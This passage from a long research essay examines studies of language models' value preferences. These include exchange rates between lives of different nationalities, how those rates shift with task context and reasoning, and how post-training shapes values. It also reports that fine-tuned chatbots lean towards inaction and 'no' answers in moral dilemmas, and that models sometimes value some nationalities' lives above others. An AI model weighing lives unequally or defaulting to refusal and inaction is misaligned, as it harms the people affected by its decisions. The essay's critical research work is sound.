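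The tone of the description explains this much better than a moral view about immigration does. Someone who wanted to give priority to the most vulnerable, or to citizens, would do so whichever name was used. But people who write "illegal aliens" tend to be hostile to the group, while people who write "undocumented immigrants" tend to be sympathetic. Learning which attitude goes with which phrase helps a network predict text. Its choice of a letter may then follow that attitude, or a prediction of what the person who used the phrase would like to hear.

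The coherence tests can't detect this problem because they treat the two names as separate outcomes. A model can rank each one firmly, without any cycles, and still give the same group of people two very different values.

Country names have fewer loaded synonyms, so tone probably accounts for less of the nationality result, though it could still contribute. Models are trained on very different kinds of text about Nigerians and Americans, and reports of lives saved in Nigeria may often come from charities and aid agencies. Researchers could test for this by replacing "Americans" with "US citizens", "people living in the United States" or "people from Ohio". The value of an American life should be much the same under all of these names.

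### A set of variations and how to read them

Any exchange rate between two nationalities is worth checking by changing the question in the following ways. Researchers should write several versions of each change, because a single rewording may affect the answer in an unusual way.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the original questions a second time |
| Surface | Ask in Korean, label the options 1 and 2, or alter the punctuation |
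| Available answers | Add "No preference" |
| Description of the outcome | Say that people die instead of saying that they are saved |
| Situation | State that the model can save only one group and that the other will die |
| Name of the group | Write "US citizens" instead of "Americans" |

Repeating the question unchanged shows how much of any difference is noise. This is necessary even for models set to give their most likely answer, because the critic who reran the code found that identical requests could return different probabilities. If two runs of the original question give rates of 9 and 11, a rate of 10 from a Korean version is within the noise, but a rate of 4 is probably an effect of the translation.

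Each version of the question needs the full range of quantities and a new fit, with "No preference" counted as half a vote for each option. Researchers should also choose the versions before seeing any results. Otherwise they could keep only the wordings that make the rate disappear, or only those that preserve it. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such experiments in advance for this reason.

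If the rate falls to about one to one, the next step is to check whether the model still reliably saves ten people over one of the same nationality. If it does, it is treating the two nationalities as equal in this version of the question, and the original rate was at least partly an artifact of the test. If it doesn't, the change to the question has stopped it from comparing lives at all, so there is no rate to report.

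A rate can shrink because nationality affects the model's choices less or because the number of lives affects them more. The imaginary model with a slope of 0.5 picked one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time, which gave a rate of ten to one. If a rewording lowers the 87% to 64% and leaves the slope unchanged, the rate falls to two to one because nationality has less effect. The rate also falls to two to one if the 87% stays the same and the slope rises to 1.66, but then nationality has as much effect as before and only the effect of the number of lives has grown.

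A rate that reverses when the group is given a different name is the most damaging result for the claim that a model values that group highly or poorly, because the rate then depends on the name. A reversal when the situation changes is harder to interpret. A model could sensibly welcome news of a rescue in Nigeria and still lean towards Americans when choosing whom to save. Both rates would then be real, but they would measure different preferences.

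If the rate holds under every change, it isn't an artifact of the test, though it could still be an artifact of training. It also might not hold when the model reasons before answering or has a real task to carry out.

The most likely result is mixed. A rate might persist under translation and new labels but shrink when the question says that the other group would die. Such a rate would reliably show which news a model prefers, but it would be a poor guide to whom the model would save. The evidence on GPT-4o so far leans towards this reading, although the evidence for shrinking comes from a single informal rerun.

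## Checking whether the preferences hold across tasks, with reasoning and in conduct

People usually ask chatbots to do tasks such as writing an article, summarising a file or sorting applications, and a preference between nationalities would cause harm in those tasks. They rarely ask how many Americans a model would give up for one Japanese person. Even if that rate stays the same under translation and new labels, it might change when the model has a task to carry out or can think before answering.

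### The same choice inside a task

Before Trhlik and colleagues turned to the value of lives, they re-examined an audit of how GPT-4o-mini compares places. In *The Silicon Gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked the model 20.3 million paired questions about countries, cities and neighbourhoods. As Trhlik and colleagues describe it, the auditors found that the model favoured the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and treated this as an intrinsic feature of generative AI. GPT-4o-mini's answers were 97% consistent when the options swapped places, and they diverged from GPT-4o's by less than 3%. But the auditors always asked each question on its own, so these results don't show what the model would choose while doing another task.

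Trhlik and colleagues cut the audit down to 15 countries, seven in the Global North and eight in the South, and six questions. Four have no right answer: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. Answers to the other two, on democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published figures. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

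In four of the five contexts, the prompt opened with a statement that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script of a vlog (a video diary). An instruction to reason within that task before choosing followed the options. The neutral context named no piece of writing. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) and then had to name one country.

The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, making 300 comparisons in total. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B's choices differed least often, in 15 of its 60 comparisons, and Claude's differed most often, in 33.

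Changing the context altered Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries in 22 of 60 comparisons, and the researchers used this model to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Rewording the lines about the task made a significant difference in three of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in eight of 150. Rewording moved a country by about a third of a place on average. On the four questions without a right answer, a change of context moved a country by about one place out of 15 on average, and by six at most. That average shift is small, but it is about three times the shift from rewording.

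The gap between North and South changed more. The researchers measured it as the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones, so a positive number means the model favours the North. The gap reaches its maximum of 7.5 when every northern country ranks above every southern one. On the questions without a right answer, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 2.68 in the neutral context, 2.61 in news articles, 2.21 in Reddit posts and school essays, and only 0.67 in vlogs.

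All five models leaned further towards the South than usual when writing vlogs, and further towards the North in the neutral context. An auditor who uses only the bare question therefore gets an answer near one end of the model's range. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average over the five contexts is about 2.1, and the neutral figure is four times the vlog figure. The models seem to treat the neutral prompt as a task of its own, even though it adds nothing to the question. Their reasoning in the neutral context was formal and used more hedges, such as "perhaps" and "seems", than in any other context.

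The developer's home country didn't determine the direction of the bias. On the questions without a right answer, Mistral's model from France, Qwen from China and Claude from the United States all leaned towards the South, while the American Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the North. This undermines the idea that generative AI as such favours rich countries. The audit's result for GPT-4o-mini could still hold, because that model was not among the five tested.

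### Lives, money and animals in five contexts

The second experiment used 50 outcomes in six groups: human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as a nuclear war. With so few outcomes, the researchers could ask about each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in every context. They then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

Separate fits are hard to compare because each has its own arbitrary zero. Trhlik and colleagues solved this by including the outcome "No change from the current state occurs" and setting its utility to zero in every context. A positive utility then means that the model prefers the outcome to no change.

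The broad order held across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two contexts, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. Even so, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events moved least, and animals and human life moved most. Reddit posts were the most unusual context, with shifts 39% larger than those between other contexts, followed by the neutral context.

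The claim about nationalities depends on whether the order of regions holds. The human-life group has 14 outcomes: one death prevented, or one healthy year of life added, in each of seven world regions. Claude's order within this group barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.98 between contexts. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen the average was 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 or so expected if a model always ranked deaths prevented above years of life but shuffled the regions at random each time.

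Whether the preferences hold depends on the model. Claude's preferences changed the most overall, but its order of regions stayed stable. In its ranking, outcomes involving lives mostly moved together past other kinds of outcomes. In the weaker models, the order of regions may be close to noise, perhaps because these models value the regions almost equally.

A main finding can still change when a whole block of values moves up or down the ranking together. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death when it wrote school essays. It did so for two regions when it wrote vlogs, and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who had tested only school essays could have reported that Claude puts the control of AI above human life in almost every region.

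### What a factor of 2.47 means

To study exchange rates, the researchers divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest.

| Model | Largest ratio over smallest, median pair | Typical shift between two contexts | Largest over smallest, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 1.30 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 1.45 | 5.4 |
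| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 1.52 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 | 25.4 |

The 2.47 is the average of the five medians. With Claude's figure of 3.68, a headline rate of ten to one measured in the context with the highest rate would be 2.7 to one in the context with the lowest. If it were measured in the context with the lowest rate, it would be 37 to one in the context with the highest.

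That calculation is only an illustration, because Trhlik et al. and Mazeika et al. measure different things under the same name. The ten-to-one rate is a number of lives, found by setting two curves equal. Each outcome in the newer study involves only one death or one year of life, so there is no curve to fit and no such number to report.

The ratio of utilities and the exchange rate in lives can diverge a great deal. Suppose a Japanese life has a utility of 3.0 and an American life 1.85, on curves with a slope of 0.5. The ratio of utilities is 1.62, but the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. If another task raises the utility of the American life to 2.4, the ratio falls to 1.25, a change by a factor of 1.3, while the exchange rate falls to 3.3, a change by a factor of three.

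The same caution applies to money. The researchers find that the ratio of a life's utility to that of a large sum varies by a factor of 1.89 across contexts, and conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That conclusion would follow if $2 million had twice the utility of $1 million. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, as it did with the number of lives in the earlier fits, the equivalent sum could change by far more than a factor of two.

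The choice of zero can also shift the ratios. If a life has a utility of 3 and a million dollars has a utility of 1, the ratio is 3. If a task then makes the model dislike the status quo, so that everything else rises by one point relative to "no change", the utilities become 4 and 2 and the ratio falls to 2, though the model would choose between the life and the money exactly as before. Something like this happened to Mistral, which strongly disliked "no change" when writing Reddit posts. Ratios also grow sharply when the lower utility is close to zero, which probably accounts for most of the very large figures in the last column.

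The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Trhlik and colleagues compared contexts with paraphrases only for the country questions, so the 2.47 has no paraphrase baseline. The typical shift between two contexts, about 1.55, is probably the fairer summary. There is still good evidence that exchange rates change with the task, but the size of the change in lives has not been measured.

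### Whose preference a task brings out

When a model ranks countries differently in a vlog, it may be predicting what a vlogger would prefer or picking the country that makes a better video, much as a ghostwriter can argue for higher taxes one day and lower taxes the next without changing her mind. One version of the prompt invited such choices by telling the model to "Compose a reddit post making your case and state which country you prefer." Claude ranked owing money higher on Reddit than in other contexts, which looks more like a choice of subject than a wish to owe money.

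Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They say this doesn't affect their conclusion, and for someone auditing a product it doesn't, because readers of the article see the country the model picked, whatever the reason. But the distinction is crucial to the claim that the values are the model's own. If the models are writing what they think the user expects, they could have one fixed set of values across all five contexts. Their answers in the neutral context could then also reflect such a guess, so nobody could assume that the ten-to-one rate came from the models' own values.

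People also decide differently in different contexts, and often they should. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the facts of 302 dilemmas instead of the task. In each dilemma, someone could break a moral rule, such as by killing a gang's leader to free hostages. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with the decision-maker's own family. Across 22 models, most changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

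In a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, human answers shifted by amounts similar to the models', but in response to different factors. People responded most to family ties (12 points), then to suffering (about 11) and explicit benefits (8). For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether a model's judgments shifted as people's did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict in 65% of the original cases, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched just 35% of the verdicts, yet its shifts were closer to people's for two of the three kinds of change. These correlations are rough because they come from 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a model could match a human population on one set of questions and differ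 from it when the circumstances change, so a human baseline from a single context isn't enough.

A family tie could be a moral reason, but writing for Reddit could not, so the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found are harder to defend as good judgment. Sauter and Schirmer report that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less to the changed facts than older ones do. If such models also respond strongly to genre, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, they would be responding too much to genre and too little to the facts. The two studies used different models and measures, so this is only a possibility.

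### Snap answers and considered answers

The ten-to-one rate came from one-letter answers. In the public discussion of the study, Mantas Mazeika wrote that he and his colleagues would soon add results showing that reasoning brings the exchange rates much closer to one. He suggested thinking of the two sets of results as "system 1" and "system 2" values, after psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic and slow, deliberate thinking.

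This could be the most important fact about the finding, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference reports no exchange rates with reasoning, so the claim rests on a remark without numbers. "Much closer to one" could mean two to one or 1.1 to one. The remark also doesn't show whether the model stopped favouring some nationalities or only became more responsive to the number of lives, which would shrink the rate too.

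The closest published comparison is by Trhlik and colleagues, who repeated the country questions on Llama 3.3 70B and the 50 outcomes on Qwen without any reasoning, and kept the line about the task.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: lead of the North, neutral context | 2.68 | 3.35 |
| Llama: lead of the North, vlog | 0.67 | 2.38 |
| Llama: same choice in both orders | 81.6% | 87.7% |
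| Qwen: largest utility ratio over smallest, median pair | 2.33 | 1.36 |
| Qwen: outcomes that moved five ranks or more | 29 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The researchers report 2.47 for Qwen with reasoning in one place and 2.33 in another. Since 2.47 is the average for all five models, 2.33 is more likely to be Qwen's own score.

The first two rows fit Mazeika's remark. When Llama could write before choosing, its preference for the North shrank by a fifth in the neutral context and by almost three-quarters in vlogs. But these questions are about vibes and beauty, and Llama's preferences between countries are weak evidence about how GPT-4o values lives.

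In the other rows, reasoning made Llama less consistent when the options swapped places, and it made Qwen's utilities depend more on the task. Both models' answers from different starting points spread out instead of converging. In Ajayi and colleagues' test on ladders of improved outcomes, however, GPT-5.4 became more coherent when it reasoned first.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies use "reasoning" to mean different things. GPT-5.4 could think before it answered. Llama and Qwen reasoned by writing a piece of text, such as a news article, and a model that has written three paragraphs praising Kenya will probably choose Kenya. In the news articles, the first sign of a verdict appeared a little over halfway through on average, so the models may have used much of the remaining text to defend a decision they had already made.

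Reasoning may also have very little effect on a model's choices. Sauter and Schirmer switched it off for their main experiment, then ran a check with it on and found only marginal differences. Their dilemmas pit a moral rule against its consequences, and a model can write a good argument for either side. But when a model compares one Japanese life with one American life, almost any explicit argument concludes that the two are equal. So Mazeika's remark is plausible for nationality, even if reasoning has little effect on other moral choices.

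If the effect is real, one interpretation is that the snap answers reveal the model's underlying values and reasoning hides them. Training rewards assistants for saying that all lives are equal, so a model with room to write will state that principle and follow it. The preference could still affect choices the model makes without reasoning first, just as a manager who sincerely believes in equal treatment may favour some applicants when she is in a hurry.

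On the other reading, the snap answers show only associations, and the answer given after reasoning is the one to attribute to the model. A person who blurts out a number and corrects it a moment later doesn't secretly believe the first one. The model has probably never encountered the question of how many Americans are worth one Japanese person, and answering with a single letter leaves it no room to work out that nationality is irrelevant. Training produced the principle it applies after reasoning just as much as it produced the snap answer.

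When a model answers differently with and without reasoning, neither answer has a special claim to be the true one, and it is more useful to ask which better predicts what the model does. A system that deliberates before allocating medicines should be judged on the answers it gives after reasoning, while a classifier that sorts thousands of messages an hour without reasoning should be judged on its immediate answers. Whether a model's reasoning amounts to reflection in the philosophical sense is a separate question.

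Researchers have yet to run a simple experiment, which is to repeat the nationality list with no reasoning, a short reasoning allowance and a long one. Alongside the rates, they could report how often the model chooses each nationality when the numbers of people are equal. They could also swap the nationalities in a finished piece of reasoning and ask the model to choose again. If its choice switched with the names, the written reasoning would be determining the choice, but if it still chose the Japanese person, the reasoning would have no effect on it.

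### From stated preference to conduct

The largest models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, matched their fitted utilities more often than not. But in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models didn't write better when promised an outcome they preferred. The answers are only statements about what a model would do, and effort is only one way a preference could show in conduct.

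Trhlik and colleagues cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) as evidence of a link between models' preferences and the advice they give and the requests they refuse. Such a link would suggest that forced choices measure something beyond how a model answers forced choices, but it wouldn't by itself show that the preference causes the conduct. A model trained on many sympathetic articles about a charity might both prefer it in a forced choice and recommend it to donors, without using any ranking.

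To test whether a preference causes conduct, researchers have to change the preference and see whether the conduct changes too. Mazeika and colleagues partly did this when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Afterwards, its free-text answers picked the option with the highest utility 30.0% of the time. If that figure is based on the new utilities, the answers changed with the preferences to some extent. But the researchers don't report the natural comparison, how often the answers still matched the old utilities.

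Sauter and Schirmer used a more precise tool, activation steering. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its sensitivity to context, and made the model more or less sensitive by adding or subtracting that direction. Researchers could look for a similar direction for nationality. If strengthening it changed both the model's forced choices and its decisions in a task, the two would share a cause inside the network.

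Models' ordinary writing gives some reason to expect small effects. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each on 100 topics, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' order on each trait changed with the context, but the differences were tiny. The median score was 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text, and the largest gap was 8 points. A forced choice can turn a faint tendency into a clear result, whereas an essay mostly reflects its topic. But tone may not reveal values, since a model could discriminate between patients while writing neutrally.

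A model's preferences may depend as much on who asks as on the task. Trhlik and colleagues report that Anthropic found that preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, in a test described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). They note that the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The result is still notable because a developer found the same kind of instability in its own model.

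None of these studies has a model distribute anything between people of different nationalities, which is what the famous rate concerns. A suitable test would borrow from studies of hiring discrimination, where researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the name. The model could act as an agent scoring requests for transfer to a specialist hospital. Half of the files would describe a Japanese patient and half an American one, with identical medical details. The model should see each file in a separate session, because two files that differ only in nationality would reveal the purpose of the test.

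The imaginary model with a rate of ten to one and a slope of 0.5 picks one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time. If its conduct followed its stated preference, the Japanese patient would get the higher score in about 87% of matched pairs, with ties counted as half. With 400 pairs, the margin of error around an even split would be about five percentage points, so the researchers could easily distinguish 87% from 50%. They could then make the American patient's condition more urgent, step by step, until the scores were equal. This would give an exchange rate based on decisions, measured in medical need.

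The researchers should also ask the forced-choice questions twice, once on their own and once in the middle of the hospital task. If only the answers given during the task predicted the scores, the model would have preferences that guide its conduct, but they would be specific to that task. If neither set of answers predicted the scores, the ten-to-one rate would only describe how the model answers a questionnaire. If both sets did, even if the rates they implied differed by a factor of two or three, it would be much harder to dismiss the rate as a product of the question.

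## Tracing where the preferences come from

GPT-4o's preference for some nationalities over others came from somewhere in its training, whether or not it would affect how the model scores hospital files. The four main possible sources are the tone of the training text, post-training that overshoots its aim, copying from other models, and deliberate design. These explanations predict different results, so experiments can tell them apart.

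### What each explanation predicts

If the tone of the training text causes the preferences, the base model should already have them, and the value a model assigns to a group should change with the group's name, as it did for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens".

A model could overshoot if human raters reward it for showing concern for poor or mistreated people. Training strengthens whatever in the network produces such answers, which may just be a crude tendency to favour groups that people usually describe as disadvantaged. The model could then apply this tendency to questions that no rater saw. The gap between the Japanese and Americans would still be hard to explain.

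Developers also train new models on the answers of older ones, which is cheaper than paying people to write examples. A model that got its values this way should match the older model in arbitrary details, such as exactly where Brazilians rank on the list, as well as in general direction.

If a company deliberately designed a model to favour some group, there should be a written record of that decision. The preference should also hold when the group is called by a different name, since the company would hardly want a synonym to reverse it.

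| Source | Lean in the base model | Differences between developers | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the text | Already present | Small, if they use similar text | Different pre-training text |
| Overshooting | Weak or absent | Depend on each company's examples and raters | Different examples or ratings |
| Copying | Weak, unless the web text includes chatbot answers | Small between a model and its teacher | Removing the teacher's answers |
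| Design | Weak or absent | Follow each company's policy | A new policy |

### How a blend can produce a ranking that nobody holds

GPT-4o's ranking need not appear in any of these sources. Suppose a model learns from three equally large groups of writers, who rank four nationalities as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Chinese | Nigerians | Japanese | Americans |
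| Group 2 | Nigerians | Japanese | Chinese | Americans |
| Group 3 | Nigerians | Chinese | Americans | Japanese |

Each time the model has to choose, it imitates one of the groups at random. It picks Nigerians over the Chinese two-thirds of the time, because groups 2 and 3 prefer Nigerians. It also picks the Chinese over the Japanese, and the Japanese over Americans, two-thirds of the time. On the other three pairs, all the groups agree.

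These choices fit a single ranking: Nigerians, Chinese, Japanese, Americans. No group holds that ranking, so a model with no view of its own can pass the coherence tests and still match none of its sources. Eleven nationalities can be ordered in almost 40 million ways, so probably few people share GPT-4o's exact order.

The size of the gaps is harder to explain this way. With a slope of 0.5 and variances that sum to 1, a two-thirds preference for Japanese lives gives a rate of only about 2.4 American lives to one Japanese life. A rate of ten to one would require a preference of about 87%. If the preference began as a blend like this one, some later step must have strengthened it, unless the model responds very weakly to the number of lives.

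### What post-training adds

Post-training can strengthen a preference the model already has. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then uses comparisons or scores to make better answers more likely. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how these stages affect a known mixture of opinions.

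The researchers took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and expanded each training question into 25 paraphrases. They then built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on them.

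Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. If the trained model gives the Democratic answer in 85% of the cases where it agrees with either party, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. All three models amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions from the training. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, so it isn't explained by models always giving their most likely answer, which would turn a 70% lean into a 100% one.

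The lean also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training had not covered, which overshooting requires. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with a group returned to near that group's share of the examples. Reasoning might therefore shrink an exchange rate without making it one-to-one if the examples already lean one way.

The training method affected amplification more than the choice of base model did. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. It was stronger when training ended with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two companies could therefore start with the same opinions in their data and end up with models whose preferences differ in strength.

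In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' values at checkpoints during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning had large effects early. When they trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

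The same base model, trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, gained only one point of neutrality but 15 points of support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. If so, the models copied a value from an older model, though nobody chose the data for that purpose. Liu and colleagues also found, in a controlled setting, that student models picked up their teachers' political preferences even from training data with no explicit opinion questions.

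Preference optimisation changed the model's values less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about them from the comparison. They call the changes minimal, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they made the two answers express clearly different values, preference optimisation did reshape the model's values.

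Post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction, which counts against the idea that it gives them all one set of values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of open models on conflicts between what a culture expects and what a person wants. Post-training moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards the person's wishes, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the culture's norms.

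None of these results rules out pre-training as a source. Liu and colleagues chose the opinions they trained on, and Bhatia and colleagues left pre-training for later work. Researchers would learn more by taking two base models with different biases and fine-tuning each on the data normally used for the other. A bias comes mainly from pre-training if it stays with the base model, and from post-training if it moves with the data. One experiment of this kind, on cognitive biases, found that pre-training was the main cause.

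*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) has a related design, with eight combinations of base model family, feedback dataset and training method, each measured at regular checkpoints. But every run starts from a model that has already been through instruction tuning, so the design can separate the effects of later feedback but can't show what was in the base model.

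One practical problem with a swap for exchange rates is that a base model may continue the question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues always began with supervised fine-tuning, partly to teach the models to reply with an option's number. For exchange rates between lives, researchers could first train the base model briefly on A-or-B questions about arithmetic, which should teach the format without any values. They could then measure the nationality rates, continue with ordinary post-training, and measure the rates again at each checkpoint.

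### Why larger models agree more

Mazeika and colleagues use what they call utility convergence as their evidence that the preferences come from pre-training. They compared the utilities of 21 models in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The more capable the two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. Utilities also varied less among models of similar capability as their MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

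They suggest that large models come to share values because they learn from overlapping text, much as they come to represent facts in similar ways. This is plausible, but every model on their list was a chat model that its developer had post-trained, often with similar aims and perhaps with text from other developers' models. The similarity could therefore come from shared pretraining text or shared post-training, and comparing finished models can't separate the two. Repeating the comparison on the base versions of the open models could help do so.

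Some of the convergence may come from less noisy answers and more accurate beliefs rather than from values. Small models give noisy answers, and noise makes two sets of utilities look less alike. Suppose all models had the same underlying ranking. If two small models' measured utilities each had a correlation of 0.5 with that ranking, and their noise was independent, their correlation with each other would be only 0.25. For two large models at 0.95, it would be 0.90. The models would appear to converge although their values had never differed. More capable models also have more accurate beliefs about the world, so they should agree more about what each outcome implies.

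Models that converge on the general list can still disagree about how to value lives. In Arctotherium's later runs, GPT-5 and its smaller versions had different preferences. If pre-training text alone determined the exchange rates between lives, models trained on similar text shouldn't differ this much.

### A moral bias that people lack

Researchers have come closer to tracing the source of another moral pattern. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 by asking them the same questions, which the work on exchange rates did not do.

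The first of its four experiments used a representative sample of 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. People often judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, a tendency called omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did, and usually endorsed doing nothing whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

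The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, but this depended on whether the altruistic option meant acting or leaving things as they were. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs for ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. An average over both kinds of question would make the models look generous and hide this difference.

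The second experiment, with 474 new participants, used two wordings of each dilemma, so that "yes" to one meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions and so contradicted themselves. The third, with 491 participants, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. According to 404 Media, reversing what "yes" and "no" meant shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

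In the fourth experiment, the researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two did not. According to the abstract, which also circulates under the title *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

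Centaur makes this more convincing, because it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce the biases. Something about training a model to be a chatbot seems to cause them. One likely reason is that raters judge one answer at a time. A cautious "no" to either version of a question may look sensible on its own, and raters can see the contradiction only when they compare the two answers. Maier told Dolan that rating answers as good or bad isn't enough to detect such biases.

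This is the clearest case so far of a moral pattern that people lack and that researchers have traced to a stage of training. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't identify which examples or ratings caused the pattern. A base model that answered at random would also show no bias towards "no", so the comparison depends on evidence that the base model was responding to the dilemma.

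*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the bias outside moral dilemmas too. It tested models that were already a generation old for a human-like tendency to agree, and found a lean towards "no" instead. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of neutral letters, answers on the "no" side rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models to separate the effects of the answer word, its position on the page, and the verdict it expresses, which a yes-no question combines. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, while the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased,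 at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had a pull of +0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed.

The models do not all share a single yes-no bias. Their differences are easier to explain by each model's post-training than by the training text they have in common, though Huang tested only finished models.

The yes-no bias can't explain GPT-4o's exchange rates, because the nationality questions don't offer "yes" or "no" as answers, and averaging over both orders of the options removes any constant pull towards one letter. But the bias does show that post-training can give a model a moral pattern that few people have and that probably no developer wanted.

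### Whether Grok's near-equal rates were designed

Arctotherium believes that xAI intended Grok 4 Fast's near-equal rates, which fit the views of the company's founder, Elon Musk, and urged the company to publish how it achieved them. xAI doesn't seem to have published an explanation, so the claim that it intended the rates is based on the rates themselves and a guess about motive.

Equal rates could also have other causes. xAI might have trained Grok to ignore loaded language in general, which would make its choices depend less on how people usually describe a group. xAI might also have used different examples or raters for reasons unrelated to the value of lives. Or Grok might respond more strongly to the number of people than other models do, which would bring all its rates closer to one.

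Running the same lists on successive versions of Grok would help separate these explanations. If the rates became equal in one version, researchers would at least know when the change happened and could compare it with what xAI has disclosed about that version. They could start with the older Grok 2, which Mazeika and colleagues included in their study.

Even proof that xAI designed Grok to value people equally would not show that other companies designed their models to value people unequally. A company that wants equal treatment has an obvious reason to test for it and correct any inequality it finds. It is much harder to see why a company would want one Japanese life to count as much as ten American ones, and Arctotherium doubts that the companies would endorse their models' exchange rates.

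### Retraining a model on simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on a citizens' assembly simulated with Llama 3.3 70B, which gives some idea of how easily such preferences change. In a real assembly, members of the public chosen by lot hear evidence and discuss an issue before deciding.

The researchers chose 12,746 pairs from a list of 373 outcomes. For each pair, they drew six profiles from US census data, which included details such as age, occupation and income. They randomly assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans. The model then voted as each of the six citizens. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, the target for that pair was 67%.

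They fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce these percentages on 10,196 of the pairs, going through the data twice. To protect its other abilities, they penalised changes in its internal activity on ordinary instructions. On the remaining pairs, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

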